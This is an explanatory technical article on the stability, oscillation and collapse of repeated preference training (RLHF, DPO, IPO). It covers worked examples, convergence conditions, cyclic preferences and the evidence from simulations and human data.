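# Stability, oscillation and collapse in repeated preference training

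## Repeated preference training as a dynamical system

Preference training adjusts a language model after its initial general training on text. People, or a second model standing in for them, compare the model's answers to the same prompt, and training then makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Developers usually repeat preference training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep revising the preference data, evaluation prompts, safety policies and reward models. When the newly trained model also supplies the answers for the next comparison, each training run shapes the data for the next. This feedback loop can be studied with the theory of dynamical systems, which describes how quantities change when the same rule is applied repeatedly. Nobody can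 write down that rule for a full language model, so much of the theory deals with small tables of preferences, and its results need to be checked against real training runs.

### One round, followed for one prompt

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A is a correct paragraph full of optics terms, and answer B is a correct paragraph in everyday words. The model's policy is its probability distribution over these answers, which in this example is 70% A and 30% B.

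A round begins when the developer samples pairs of answers from the policy. Labellers compare each pair, and 80% of them prefer B. The developer then either updates the policy directly on the comparisons or uses them to fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a numerical score, and trains the policy to score well on it. The round ends when the new policy replaces the old one, and the developer samples from the new policy in the next round.

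Early versions of this loop were only partly closed. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described these steps as a cycle to repeat, but the team revised its procedures as labels came in and did not run the cycle exactly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, also allows for the steps to be repeated continuously, but most of its comparisons came from models fine-tuned on human demonstrations and only some from models already trained with reinforcement learning.

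The Bradley-Terry model (1952) turns comparisons into scores by assigning each answer a reward r and setting the probability that B beats A at 1/(1 + exp(r(A) − r(B))). Only differences between rewards matter. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and the 80% of the example corresponds to a gap of 1.39. The model places all answers on a single scale, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) replaced the human labellers with a large reward model whose scores pass through the Bradley-Terry formula, so cyclic preferences could not arise in their runs. In the RLHF lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert adds that real preferences drift during and after labelling and change with the framing of the question.

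A policy trained on reward alone would drift towards the single highest-scoring answer, and towards odd answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The usual remedy is a KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between their new probability and their probability under a reference policy, often the model as it stood before preference training. Training maximises the expected reward minus this divergence times a weight. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety. The best policy under the penalty has a simple form:

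new probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(β r(y))

Here β, the update strength, is the inverse of the penalty's weight (many papers use β for the weight itself). With β = 1 and the current policy as reference, the odds of B against A rise fourfold, from 3:7 to 12:7, and B's share rises from 30% to 63%. B's share would instead rise to 46% with β = 0.5 and to 87% with β = 2.

Rafailov and colleagues' Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives the logarithm of the ratio between policy and reference, divided by β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, so the trainer can fit the policy to the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss. Each update raises the likelihood of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, most strongly where the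 policy's implied ranking is wrong. In the example, with plenty of data, DPO has the same optimum as before, 63%.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness in DPO that Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) addresses. As a preference nears certainty, the Bradley-Terry gap grows without limit and overwhelms the KL penalty. This is common with small samples. If the true preference for B is 80% and there are three labels, all three favour B about half the time, and DPO's optimum then gives A a probability of zero whatever the penalty's weight. IPO scores an answer by its average chance of beating an answer from the comparison data, which cannot exceed 1. In the example, B scores 0.71 and A scores 0.41, so with β = 1, IPO raises B's probability only from 30% to 37%. Unanimous labels would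 raise it to 41%. With three or more answers, the score also depends on which opponents the data contain, so the sampling policy directly affects the update.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method commonly used where a program can check the answer. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers from a recent copy of the policy and scores them. It then computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, limits how far any one update can move the policy, and adds a KL penalty. A group in which every answer receives the same reward contributes nothing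 to the reward part of the update.

### State, update map and fixed point

The state of a loop is everything the next round depends on, and the update map is the rule that takes one state to the next. A fixed point is a state that the map leaves unchanged. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) write repeated IPO in this form. The policy is the state, and the map has three settings. The update strength is β. Reference tracking, α, runs from 0, where the reference policy stays fixed, to 1, where the current policy replaces it every round. The on-policy share, λ, is the fraction of compared answers that comes from the current policy instead of a fixed source.

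For the two answers about the sky, the map fits on one line. Let x be the logarithm of the odds of B against A. The difference between the two IPO scores is 0.30 whatever the mix of answers in the data, so λ drops out and

x(t+1) = α x(t) + (1 − α) x(ref) + 0.30 β

With α = 0.5 and β = 1, and with the original policy as both the starting point and the fixed part of the reference, B's share rises from 30% to 37%, 40% and 42% over the first three rounds and approaches a fixed point at 44%. The distance to the fixed point, measured in x, halves every round. With α = 1, x rises by 0.30 every round, so there is no fixed point and B's share approaches 100%.

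Real pipelines differ in what they pass from one round to the next, and so in what their state contains. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) comes closest to the simple picture because it trains each model from the previous one, on preference pairs that the previous model generated. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) restarts both the policy and the reward model from their base versions each round, so earlier rounds affect later ones only through the data their models produced.

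A loop also has memory when it keeps training on old data. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the developers of Meta's Llama 2 kept 1.5 million open-source comparisons in the data mix throughout. Asghari and colleagues tested a periodic scheme that refits the reward model on all comparisons gathered so far, so the newest batch makes up half of the data in the second round and a tenth in the tenth. Such a loop reacts less and less to its latest output, so a map that stays the same from round to round describes it poorly.

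### Growth factors and local stability

The update map of a smooth system is nearly linear close to a fixed point. If a single number e measures the departure from the fixed point, then e(t+1) = r e(t), and the growth factor r determines how the departure changes over time. In the two-answer example, r equals α. The table shows how an initial departure of 1 changes in five loops.

| Growth factor | Departure after rounds 0 to 6 | Behaviour |
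|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 | smooth return |
| −0.5 | 1, −0.50, 0.25, −0.13, 0.06, −0.03, 0.02 | return with alternating sign |
| 1.1 | 1, 1.10, 1.21, 1.33, 1.46, 1.61, 1.77 | runaway |
| −1.1 | 1, −1.10, 1.21, −1.33, 1.46, −1.61, 1.77 | growing alternation |
| complex pair, size 0.9, angle 60° | 1, 0.45, −0.41, −0.73, −0.33, 0.30, 0.53 | decaying six-round cycle |

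The last row needs a state with at least two numbers, such as the shares of two answers out of three. Each round rotates the departure by 60 degrees and shrinks it by a tenth, so after six rounds it points in its original direction at 0.9⁶ = 0.53 of its initial size. The second number can also be a remembered previous value of a single quantity, as in the recurrence e(t+1) = 0.9 e(t) − 0.81 e(t−1), which yields the same row. A policy whose reference is a moving average of its own past has this sort of memory, because the average is part of the state.

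When the state consists of many numbers, it has many growth factors, which are the eigenvalues of the linearised map. The fixed point is locally stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, and unstable if any has an absolute value above 1. These conditions describe behaviour only near the fixed point. A large enough perturbation can move a locally stable loop to a different fixed point. An unstable loop cannot keep diverging forever, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. It ends up near a corner where one answer has nearly all the probability, at another fixed point, or in a lasting cycle.

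A stronger guarantee comes from a contraction, a map that brings any two states closer together. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeatedly applying it converges to that point from any starting state. Chen and colleagues prove that repeated IPO is a contraction when α and the product βλ are small enough. No such proof is available for RLHF on a full language model. According to Lambert, the field adopted reinforcement learning's optimisers without their convergence guarantees, which assume a single reward in closed form.

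### Optimiser steps, rounds and product releases

A growth factor measures change per time step, and preference training has more than one kind of step. The shortest is the optimiser step, a small change to the model's weights after one batch. A round contains many of these. In the periodic scheme of Asghari and colleagues, a batch holds 64 prompts and a round gathers 400 batches, or 25,600 comparisons, so their 200,000 training prompts last for about eight rounds. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses the name "iterative RLHF" only for infrequent updates on large batches like these.

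When humans do the labelling, a round tends to take a week or more. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* reports that Anthropic iterated weekly, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over six weeks. Product releases occur on the slowest timescale. Between releases, the developer may change the base model, the labelling instructions and the mix of prompts, and the public may change what it asks.

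Results do not carry over from one timescale to another because each has its own update map. Within a round, the reward model is usually fixed, and the optimiser moves the policy toward the best one under that reward model. It can converge smoothly in every round while the best policy oscillates from round to round. Training can also break down partway through a round even when the loop would be stable if the optimiser found the exact solution each time.

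Chen and colleagues' map assumes that each round of training reaches its optimum. If the trainer stops halfway there, the growth factor near the fixed point becomes the average of 1 and r. Stopping early can therefore cure overshoot, since r = −1.1 becomes −0.05 and the growing alternation vanishes within a few rounds. It only slows a runaway drift, since r = 1.1 becomes 1.05.

If the training rule changes from one model release to the next, there is no single map with a fixed point to analyse. A handful of releases is also a very short series from which to estimate a growth factor.

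### Telling oscillation from look-alikes

Oscillation here means repeated movement around a state, beyond what noise alone can explain. A win rate near 50% on 1,000 prompts, with one yes-or-no verdict each, has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so two evaluations of the same policy can easily differ by three or four points. Independent random numbers also peak every three points on average, so a plot of them over a dozen rounds can be mistaken for a cycle.

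Noise can affect the training loop itself, as well as the measurements. In a loop like the one in the table's last row, each round's sampling error starts a new decaying cycle, so the plot shows an irregular six-round oscillation that persists. Ten times as many comparisons per round would shrink this oscillation about threefold but would not change the size of a cycle around an unstable fixed point, so collecting more data can distinguish the two.

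Forgetting is the loss of an earlier skill during training on something new. On its own, it makes a skill decline without recovering. But if the developer alternates between, say, helpfulness data and safety data, each skill will rise and fall with the schedule. The schedule causes this oscillation, not the feedback, so holding the data mix constant should make it disappear.

A single reversal is even weaker evidence of a cycle. Quality that rises and then falls may reflect overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real quality drops, or a single overshoot before the system settles. Observing a six-round cycle twice takes twelve rounds, or twelve weeks at one round a week, which is double the length of the contract in Lambert's example.

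### Four outcomes

A loop settles when successive policies differ less and less and approach a fixed point. It oscillates when the policies swing around such a point, whether the swings die out or persist.

Collapse is the concentration of the policy on one or a few answers. It can happen smoothly, at high reward, and while the policy converges. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulations, on a table of four answers with α = 0.95, the policy converged to a state that put all its probability on the best answer. The early signs of collapse are familiar in real language models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's account of its weekly rounds, warned that RLHF tends to lower the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and that this would narrow the data for later rounds. The team partly countered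 the effect by deploying several snapshots of the model at once.

Abrupt failure is a sudden and lasting loss of reward or of coherent output during a run. Fixed-point analysis does little to predict it, since it often starts in the optimiser. Asghari and colleagues, who trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, report that earlier online algorithms "tank" after some number of batches. A lower learning rate delayed the drop but reduced performance. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented the drop in their runs.

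Of these terms, only abrupt failure implies anything about quality, and settling is the easiest to misread. The two-answer loop with α = 0.5 and β = 1 is stable, but it settles with B at 44%, so the model keeps giving most users the answer that four in five labellers like less. Raising β to 4 moves the settling point to 83% and leaves the growth factor at 0.5. The arithmetic would be the same if B were a fluent but wrong answer that labellers liked. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong.

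## Convergence and oscillation under cyclic preferences

With two answers, the growth factor of repeated IPO equals α, which is never negative, so the policy settles or drifts but cannot oscillate. A third answer changes this. Suppose labellers choose between three answers to the prompt about the sky, and 80% of them prefer A to B, B to C and C to A:

| Chance of winning | against A | against B | against C |
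|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| C | 80% | 20% | 50% |

When a policy mostly answers A, most of the next round's comparisons include A. C beats A, so it does well in those comparisons and training raises its share. Once C is common, B does well, and once B is common, A does well again. Chen and colleagues' model predicts when this oscillation dies out and when it continues indefinitely.

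### The update for any number of answers

Let P be the preference matrix, as in the table, and let μ be the sampling distribution, which gives the probability that each answer enters a comparison. The answers' IPO scores, which are their average chances of beating an opponent from μ, form the list Pμ. At the best policy under the KL penalty, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so the quantity

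score − (1/β) log(new probability / reference probability)

must be the same for every answer. The logarithm of each new probability is therefore the logarithm of its reference probability, plus β times the score, plus a constant. The softmax function, which exponentiates a list of numbers and divides by the total, takes care of the constant:

new policy = softmax(log reference + β P μ)

The loop closes because the reference and the sampling distribution both depend on the current policy π(t). Up to a constant, the logarithm of the reference is α log π(t) + (1 − α) log π(ref). The sampling distribution is λ π(t) + (1 − λ) π(0), where π(0) is the fixed source of answers. Putting these into the update gives

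π(t+1) = softmax( α log π(t) + (1 − α) log π(ref) + β P [λ π(t) + (1 − λ) π(0)] )

The current policy enters this formula in two places. It carries earlier log-probabilities forward through α, and it determines which opponents the answers are compared with through λ. The second dependence is how a cycle in P can make the policy cycle. In the two-answer example, λ made no difference because each answer had only one possible rival.

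### A condition that guarantees convergence

Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of P leaves a matrix of margins, M = P − 1/2. The subtraction lowers every score by the same amount, which softmax ignores, so only the margins matter. Define the length of a list of numbers as the square root of the sum of their squares, and let ‖M‖ be the largest factor by which M can lengthen a list. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single fixed point from any start if

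α + (βλ/2) ‖M‖ < 1

The proof applies one round to each of two policies, p and q, and compares the results. Let x and y be the vectors of log-probabilities of p and q, each shifted so that its entries average zero. The fixed reference and the fixed source contribute the same terms to both updates, so the difference between the results is α(x − y) + βλM(p − q), apart from a shift that cannot increase its length. That length is at most α‖x − y‖ + βλ‖M‖‖p − q‖.

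It remains to bound ‖p − q‖. The largest factor by which softmax can scale a small change in x is the largest variance, over all unit vectors v, of an entry of v drawn at random from the policy. Two entries of a unit vector differ by at most √2, and a quantity confined to an interval of width w has a variance of at most w²/4, so this variance is at most 1/2. The distance between two policies is therefore at most half the distance between their log-probabilities, and one round multiplies the distance between x and y by at most α + (βλ/2)‖M‖. The map is a contraction when that factor is below 1.

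For the cyclic table with margin a, the norm ‖M‖ is √3 a. If a = 0.3, as in the example, and α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the condition becomes 0.5 + 0.26β < 1, which holds for β below about 1.92.

Chen and colleagues also give a version of the condition that can be checked without knowing the preferences. With K answers, ‖M‖ is at most (K − 1)/2, so α + βλ(K − 1)/4 < 1 is enough. For the same α and λ, this allows β up to 1 with three answers but only 0.02 with a hundred, and a language model can produce far more than a hundred answers to almost any prompt. Much of this tightening comes from counting equivalent answers separately. If each of A, B and C comes in ten paraphrases that labellers and the reference policy treat alike, ‖M‖ grows tenfold and the guaranteed range shrinks to β < 0.19, but the combined shares of the three groups evolve exactly as before. The condition is therefore more informative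 when K counts groups of equivalent answers instead of individual texts.

### Where the balanced policy loses stability

When the reference and the fixed source are uniform over the three answers, the uniform policy is a fixed point because every answer wins half of its comparisons. It is also the Nash equilibrium of the table, meaning no other policy beats it on average. Its growth factors show what happens to a small departure from it.

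Near the uniform policy, softmax turns a small change in log-probabilities into a change in shares a third as large. The linearised update is therefore

x(t+1) = α x(t) + (βλ/3) M x(t)

For the cyclic table, M rotates x, the departure from the balanced policy, by a quarter turn and multiplies its length by a√3. Each round therefore keeps a fraction α of x and adds a perpendicular component βλa/√3 times as long as x. The growth factors are the complex numbers α ± iβλa/√3. Their squared magnitude is α² + a²β²λ²/3, and the balanced policy is unstable when this exceeds 1.

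With a = 0.3, α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the squared size is 0.25 + 0.03β², which reaches 1 at β = 5. The growth factors there are 0.5 ± 0.87i. They have size 1 and an angle of 60 degrees, so the policy takes six rounds to go around once. (The decaying six-round cycle in the earlier table of growth factors is the same loop with α = 0.45 and β = 4.5.) Running the full update from a start of 40% A, 30% B and 30% C gives these shares for A:

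| β | A's share in rounds 0 to 12 (%) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 40, 37, 33, 32, 32, 33, 33, 34, 34, 34, 33, 33, 33 |
| 5 | 40, 36, 30, 27, 30, 36, 40, 36, 30, 27, 30, 36, 40 |
| 8 | 40, 36, 23, 18, 36, 69, 45, 10, 2, 15, 75, 73, 18 |

At β = 3 the policy overshoots slightly and settles. At β = 5 it circles with almost constant amplitude. At β = 8 the swings grow until one answer at a time holds most of the probability. A leads in rounds 10 and 11, C in 12 and 13, and B in 14 and 15. Even β = 5 is a strong update, since a single round would multiply an answer's odds by 12 if there were only two answers and labellers unanimously preferred that one.

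The guarantee covers values only up to 1.92, although training is stable up to 5, because the proof must hold for every policy. In the worst case, when a policy splits its probability evenly between two answers, softmax halves distances. At the uniform policy over three answers, it divides them by three, and using this factor of one third would raise the threshold from 1.92 to 2.89. The proof also adds the retained departure and the new piece as though they pointed in the same direction, but near the uniform policy they are at right angles. Accounting for this as well raises the threshold to 5.

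For β between 1.92 and 5, the theory guarantees a return to balance only from nearby starting points. In the example, the shares appear to return from distant ones too. In a run with β = 4 that starts at 98% A, A's share falls to 13% by the fourth round, rises to 46% by the seventh, and then moves closer to one third.

A lower on-policy share has the same effect on stability as a weaker update. If half of the compared answers come from the fixed source, the balanced policy stays stable up to β = 10. Chen and colleagues take this as a formal argument for the common practice of mixing fresh and fixed data.

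Setting α = 1 makes the balanced policy unstable however small β is. The reference then moves with the policy, so nothing pulls the policy back towards the centre. Each round takes a straight step at right angles to the current departure, and such a step always ends slightly farther out. Stopping each round halfway to its optimum does not help, because the halfway point also lies farther out. (With α = 0.5, the same early stopping raises the threshold from 5 to about 7.6.)

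This instability can be too slow to matter. With a = 0.3, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a departure takes about 185 rounds to double and about 73 rounds to complete one cycle. Over the eight rounds that a large training run might last, the policy would seem to drift slowly in one direction.

### Other tables and DPO

The linearised calculation extends to any table of three answers. Add the margins around the loop: A's margin over B, B's over C, and C's over A, with a minus sign for a loss. Call the total s. At a fixed point with shares p(A), p(B) and p(C), the squared size of the growth factors is

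α² + β²λ² s² p(A) p(B) p(C)

In the example, s is 0.9 and the formula gives the earlier result. If A's margin over C equals the sum of A's margin over B and B's margin over C, then s is zero and the policy does not rotate. A table with a clear ranking can still have a nonzero s, and a stable policy then spirals into its fixed point instead of approaching it directly. Because the formula multiplies the shares of the three answers, a cycle has little effect if any of them is rare.

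Weak cycles need very strong updates to sustain an oscillation. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1 as before, reducing the majorities from 80% to 55% raises the β at which the balanced policy loses stability from 5 to 30. One round at β = 30 would multiply the odds of a unanimously preferred answer by more than three million.

Chen and colleagues apply the same analysis to DPO and find growth factors of α ± 4iβλa/√3. The factor of 4 arises because DPO works with log-odds, which change four times as fast as the win probability near 50%. In the example, DPO therefore loses stability at β = 1.25. In each round, DPO fits one Bradley-Terry score per answer, which always produces a consistent ranking. It can still cycle because, when the preferences are cyclic, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the data contain, so the ranking changes as the policy does.

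The convergence guarantee for DPO is much weaker than the one for IPO. In the three-answer example, with α = λ = 0.5 and a uniform fixed source, the guarantee requires β below 0.007, although the balanced policy remains locally stable up to β = 2.5. When all the data are on-policy, the theorem does not guarantee convergence.

### The HelpSteer simulations

To test the theory on human data, Chen and colleagues used HelpSteer, an Nvidia dataset of 35,331 answers written by language models. Human raters scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each prompt with at least four answers, the team selected four at random, which gave 7,497 sets. For each of the six pairs in a set, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the logistic function to convert the difference in scores into a preference probability. A one-point lead became a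 73% preference, and a two-point lead 88%.

Of the resulting matrices, 118 contained a cycle. Another 4,924 were strongly transitive, meaning the answers can be ranked and the preference between any two is at least as strong as the preference between either one and any answer ranked between them. The team dropped the remaining 2,455.

They then applied the IPO update to each matrix for 3,000 rounds, with the initial policy, the reference and the fixed source all uniform. In the main runs they kept λ at 0.5 and varied α and the product βλ. They measured oscillation by the variance of each answer's probability over time, after discarding the early rounds. This variance is zero if the policy converges.

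Averaged over the 118 cyclic matrices, oscillation grew with α and with βλ. It stayed close to zero for most values of α when β and λ were small. At high settings, the amount of oscillation varied widely between matrices, and some oscillated visibly only at much higher settings than others. In the DPO version of the experiment, oscillation again grew with β and λ, but α had little effect.

The team plotted one cyclic matrix in detail. Three of its answers beat each other in a circle, each with a 73% majority, and the fourth ties with one of them and loses to the other two. The policy converges at low settings and, according to the paper, oscillates without converging at two higher ones, α = 0.45 with βλ = 8 and α = 0.9 with βλ = 0.4. The growth factors confirm the oscillation at α = 0.45. But at α = 0.9 and βλ = 0.4, the growth factor at any fixed point of this matrix is at most about 0.91,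 so any swings should die out within a few dozen rounds. With βλ = 4 the growth factor would exceed 1, so the printed 0.4 is probably a misprint.

In another set of runs, the team replaced the exact preference probabilities with the results of five simulated comparisons per pair. They drew 50 such samples for each setting and kept each one fixed throughout its run. Weak oscillations stayed in step across samples, but strong ones differed in timing, size and period, so they partly cancelled in the average. In real training, a developer who tracks only the average over thousands of prompts could likewise see a flat line while the answers to individual prompts keep changing.

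The experiment supports the claim that Chen and colleagues' map oscillates on many cyclic matrices besides the symmetric one in the proof. They read the results as a sign that oscillation arises broadly in preference matrices from real human feedback, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The experiment used no language model; each policy was a list of four probabilities, optimized exactly in every round.

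The cycles also result from how the preferences were constructed. HelpSteer's raters scored answers one at a time rather than choosing between pairs, so the scores on any single attribute give a consistent ranking. A cycle can appear only if the criterion changes from pair to pair, as when A beats B on helpfulness, B beats C on correctness and C beats A on coherence.

Real labellers may well change criteria in this way, but if each picked one independently, the preference probability for a pair would be an average over all five attributes. Using a single random attribute for each pair assumes that all labellers switch together, which exaggerates the margins. Even so, only 1.6% of the 7,497 matrices were cyclic.

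Other work shows how easily mixed criteria produce cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately built four cyclic test sets, each with 216 to 363 examples, by switching between criteria such as honesty and helpfulness in another dataset, UltraFeedback. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treated six measures of a language model, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters in an election between models. It found at least one majority cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam benchmark. Because the search covered every combination of three measures and a single cycle was enough to count a subject, the result shows that almost every subject contains a cycle but gives little indication of how common cycles are among all possible comparisons.

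### How common cyclic preferences are

Majority preferences can be cyclic even when every labeller is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If a third of labellers rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Three answers can be ranked in six ways, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) estimates by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixes of those rankings produce a cycle. Under the paper's assumptions about labellers, the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. The 6% figure treats every mix as equally likely, whereas real labellers agree about many answers. Cycles among poor answers also matter much less than cycles among the best ones. If one good answer beats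 all the rest, the policy gives poor answers little probability, so cycles among them barely move it.

The most direct evidence on people comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two language models' answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) started with 57,477 votes and removed ties and rarely compared pairs, which left 15,001 votes covering 32 models and 74 pairs. It measured the share of the pattern in these votes that no single scale of model quality can reproduce. Because random voting noise also creates such a pattern, the paper compared the real votes with 2,000 artificial sets generated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The real votes were more cyclic than the artificial ones. This result held when the minimum number of votes per pair changed from 100 to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008).

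This is reasonable evidence that human votes depart from a single scale, but it does not show that people have cyclic preferences among answers to the same prompt. The analysis compares whole models and pools votes from many users and prompts. One model may win against a second mainly on coding questions and lose to a third mainly on creative writing. The paper notes that pooling can produce the pattern. Votes can also depart from the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle, since the strengths of the preferences can be inconsistent even when their directions agree with a ranking.

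Large preference datasets are less useful for studying cyclic preferences than their size suggests. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, collected 1.3 million human judgments between pairs of long answers, but they tested consistency only in language-model judges. One of their main sources, SHP-2, infers preferences from online forums. It counts a comment as preferred to another if it was posted later and has a higher score. Because this rule compares only times and scores, the inferred preferences can never form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences do. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, meaning preferences that violate a consistent ranking.

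Building such a dataset would be expensive. Distinguishing a 55% majority from an even split with reasonable confidence takes around 400 votes, so comparing each pair in a single set of three answers would take about 1,200. Most prompts in preference datasets receive only a few votes.

More is known about language-model judges, which matter because they often replace human labellers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found an intransitivity rate of 10.8% for the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference* found a rate of 2% for one set of labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also found that judges that ranked answers in pairs were more intransitive when they reasoned step by step first, even though the reasoning made them more accurate.

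Pooling may also cause some of these cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) repeatedly asked a language model to choose between items from a fixed set. The pooled choices contained cycles, which the paper explains as a mixture of several consistent orderings that apply on different occasions. The training update depends on the average preference, so a cycle that exists only in the pooled data changes the policy in the same way as a cycle in one person's preferences.

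Political elections provide a longer record. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found a real majority cycle in a poll on whom Danish voters wanted as prime minister. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox*, reviewed the evidence and considered the paradox's practical importance unsettled. *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* (2025) examined 253 election polls from 59 countries and found no robust majority cycle in any of them. Elections are an imperfect guide, because voters often judge parties along a shared left-right scale, which discourages cycles, while answers to a prompt can differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else. Still, the election data are a reason not to assume that cycles are common just because simple models of random voters produce them.

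The evidence makes weak or occasional cycles plausible, but strong ones, like the 80% example, have no support from human data. A cycle's strength matters as much as its frequency, because a cycle with 55% majorities sustains an oscillation only under updates that few developers would use.

### Oscillation with consistent preferences

Persistent oscillation can also arise without cyclic preferences. Jehiel and Satpathy (2026), in *Learning to Choose with Categories*, study a learner who faces a changing menu of options and sorts them into classes, as a diner might sort wines by region. The learner tracks the average payoff it has received from each class so far. It usually picks the class on the menu with the highest average and occasionally tries another. Every option has a fixed average payoff, so all the options can be ranked on a single scale.

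The learner's choices nevertheless change what it learns. A class can contain different options on different menus, and the learner sees only the payoff of the option it picks. The value of a class therefore depends on which menus the learner tends to pick it from.

Jehiel and Satpathy build their example from three classes, here called X, Y and Z, and three equally likely menus. One menu offers X and Y, another Y and Z, and the third only Z. The version of Y offered with X has a high payoff, and the version offered with Z has a low one. Z has a high payoff when offered with Y and a low one when offered alone.

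Suppose the learner starts to favour X on the menu with X and Y, where Y pays well. It now receives fewer of Y's good payoffs, so its value for Y falls, and it begins to choose Z on the menu with Y and Z, where Y pays badly. It then receives few of Y's bad payoffs. The few payoffs it still receives from Y are mostly good ones from the menu with X, so its value for Y recovers. The learner returns to Y on both menus, receives the bad payoffs again, and lowers its value for Y again.

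In the symmetric version of the example, the three classes have equal values at the only steady state. This state becomes unstable once the learner's sensitivity, or how steeply its choices respond to differences in value, exceeds 8. Jehiel and Satpathy prove that the effect persists under small changes to the payoffs and menu probabilities. For a range of such problems, the learner's values end up in a lasting cycle with probability 1 whenever its sensitivity is high enough.

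Each new payoff counts for less as experience accumulates. This slows learning but doesn't stop the cycle, so each swing takes more choices than the one before, by a roughly constant factor. On a plot against the number of choices, an observer could mistake these lengthening swings for convergence.

In the example, the better choice on each menu agrees with a single ranking of the classes, Z over Y over X, so the preferences are not cyclic. The values oscillate because options with different payoffs share one value, and that value is used to choose which of them to sample. Oscillation requires at least three classes, since Jehiel and Satpathy prove that with two the values always approach a steady state. With any number of classes, the values also approach a steady state if the payoffs that a class loses to a more attractive rival are never better than the class's average. Losing those payoffs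 raises the average of what remains, which counteracts the rival's gain.

A reward model could behave like the theorem's learner if it failed to distinguish two kinds of answer. For instance, it might give all confident explanations the same score, which would then depend on the current policy's mix of right and wrong ones. The theorem does not establish that this happens in preference training. Its learner has no reference policy or KL penalty, both of which could damp the swings, and it receives payoffs directly instead of comparisons.

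Cyclic preferences make training oscillate persistently when updates are strong enough. Momentum and delay in the optimiser can also make training oscillate, even when the rewards are perfectly consistent.

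## Learning rules that reach an equilibrium of cyclic preferences

When the leading answers to a prompt form a cycle, each loses to another, so there is no best answer for training to find. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) instead targets a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies answer the same prompt and the policy whose answer people prefer wins. At this equilibrium is a policy that no other beats on average, and the minimax theorem guarantees that every preference matrix has at least one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also calls such a policy a von Neumann winner, and credits Wang and colleagues with considering this form of learning slightly earlier.

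If one answer beats all the others, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. It mixes answers only when the best ones beat each other in a circle, as in the 80% cycle of the previous section, where it gives each answer a third of the time. The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. It is twice the amount by which the strongest opponent's win rate against the policy exceeds 50%. If a policy answers A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, an opponent that always answers C wins 62% of comparisons, so the gap is 0.24.

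Munos and colleagues also replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, which gives each answer a single score, it can represent cyclic preferences. Its estimate for a given pair depends much less on which policy supplied the training data.

### Why the plain update moves outward

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, the repeated IPO update with α = 1 and λ = 1. The balanced policy is unstable under this update at any β. Self-play is also called multiplicative weights, because each round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × score) and then rescales the probabilities.

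With β = 2 and a starting policy of 60% A, 20% B and 20% C, A wins 50% of comparisons against the policy, B wins 38% and C wins 62%. One update changes the policy to 59.3% A, 15.6% B and 25.1% C. C's share rises, as it should, but most of the gain comes from B, whose share was already too low.

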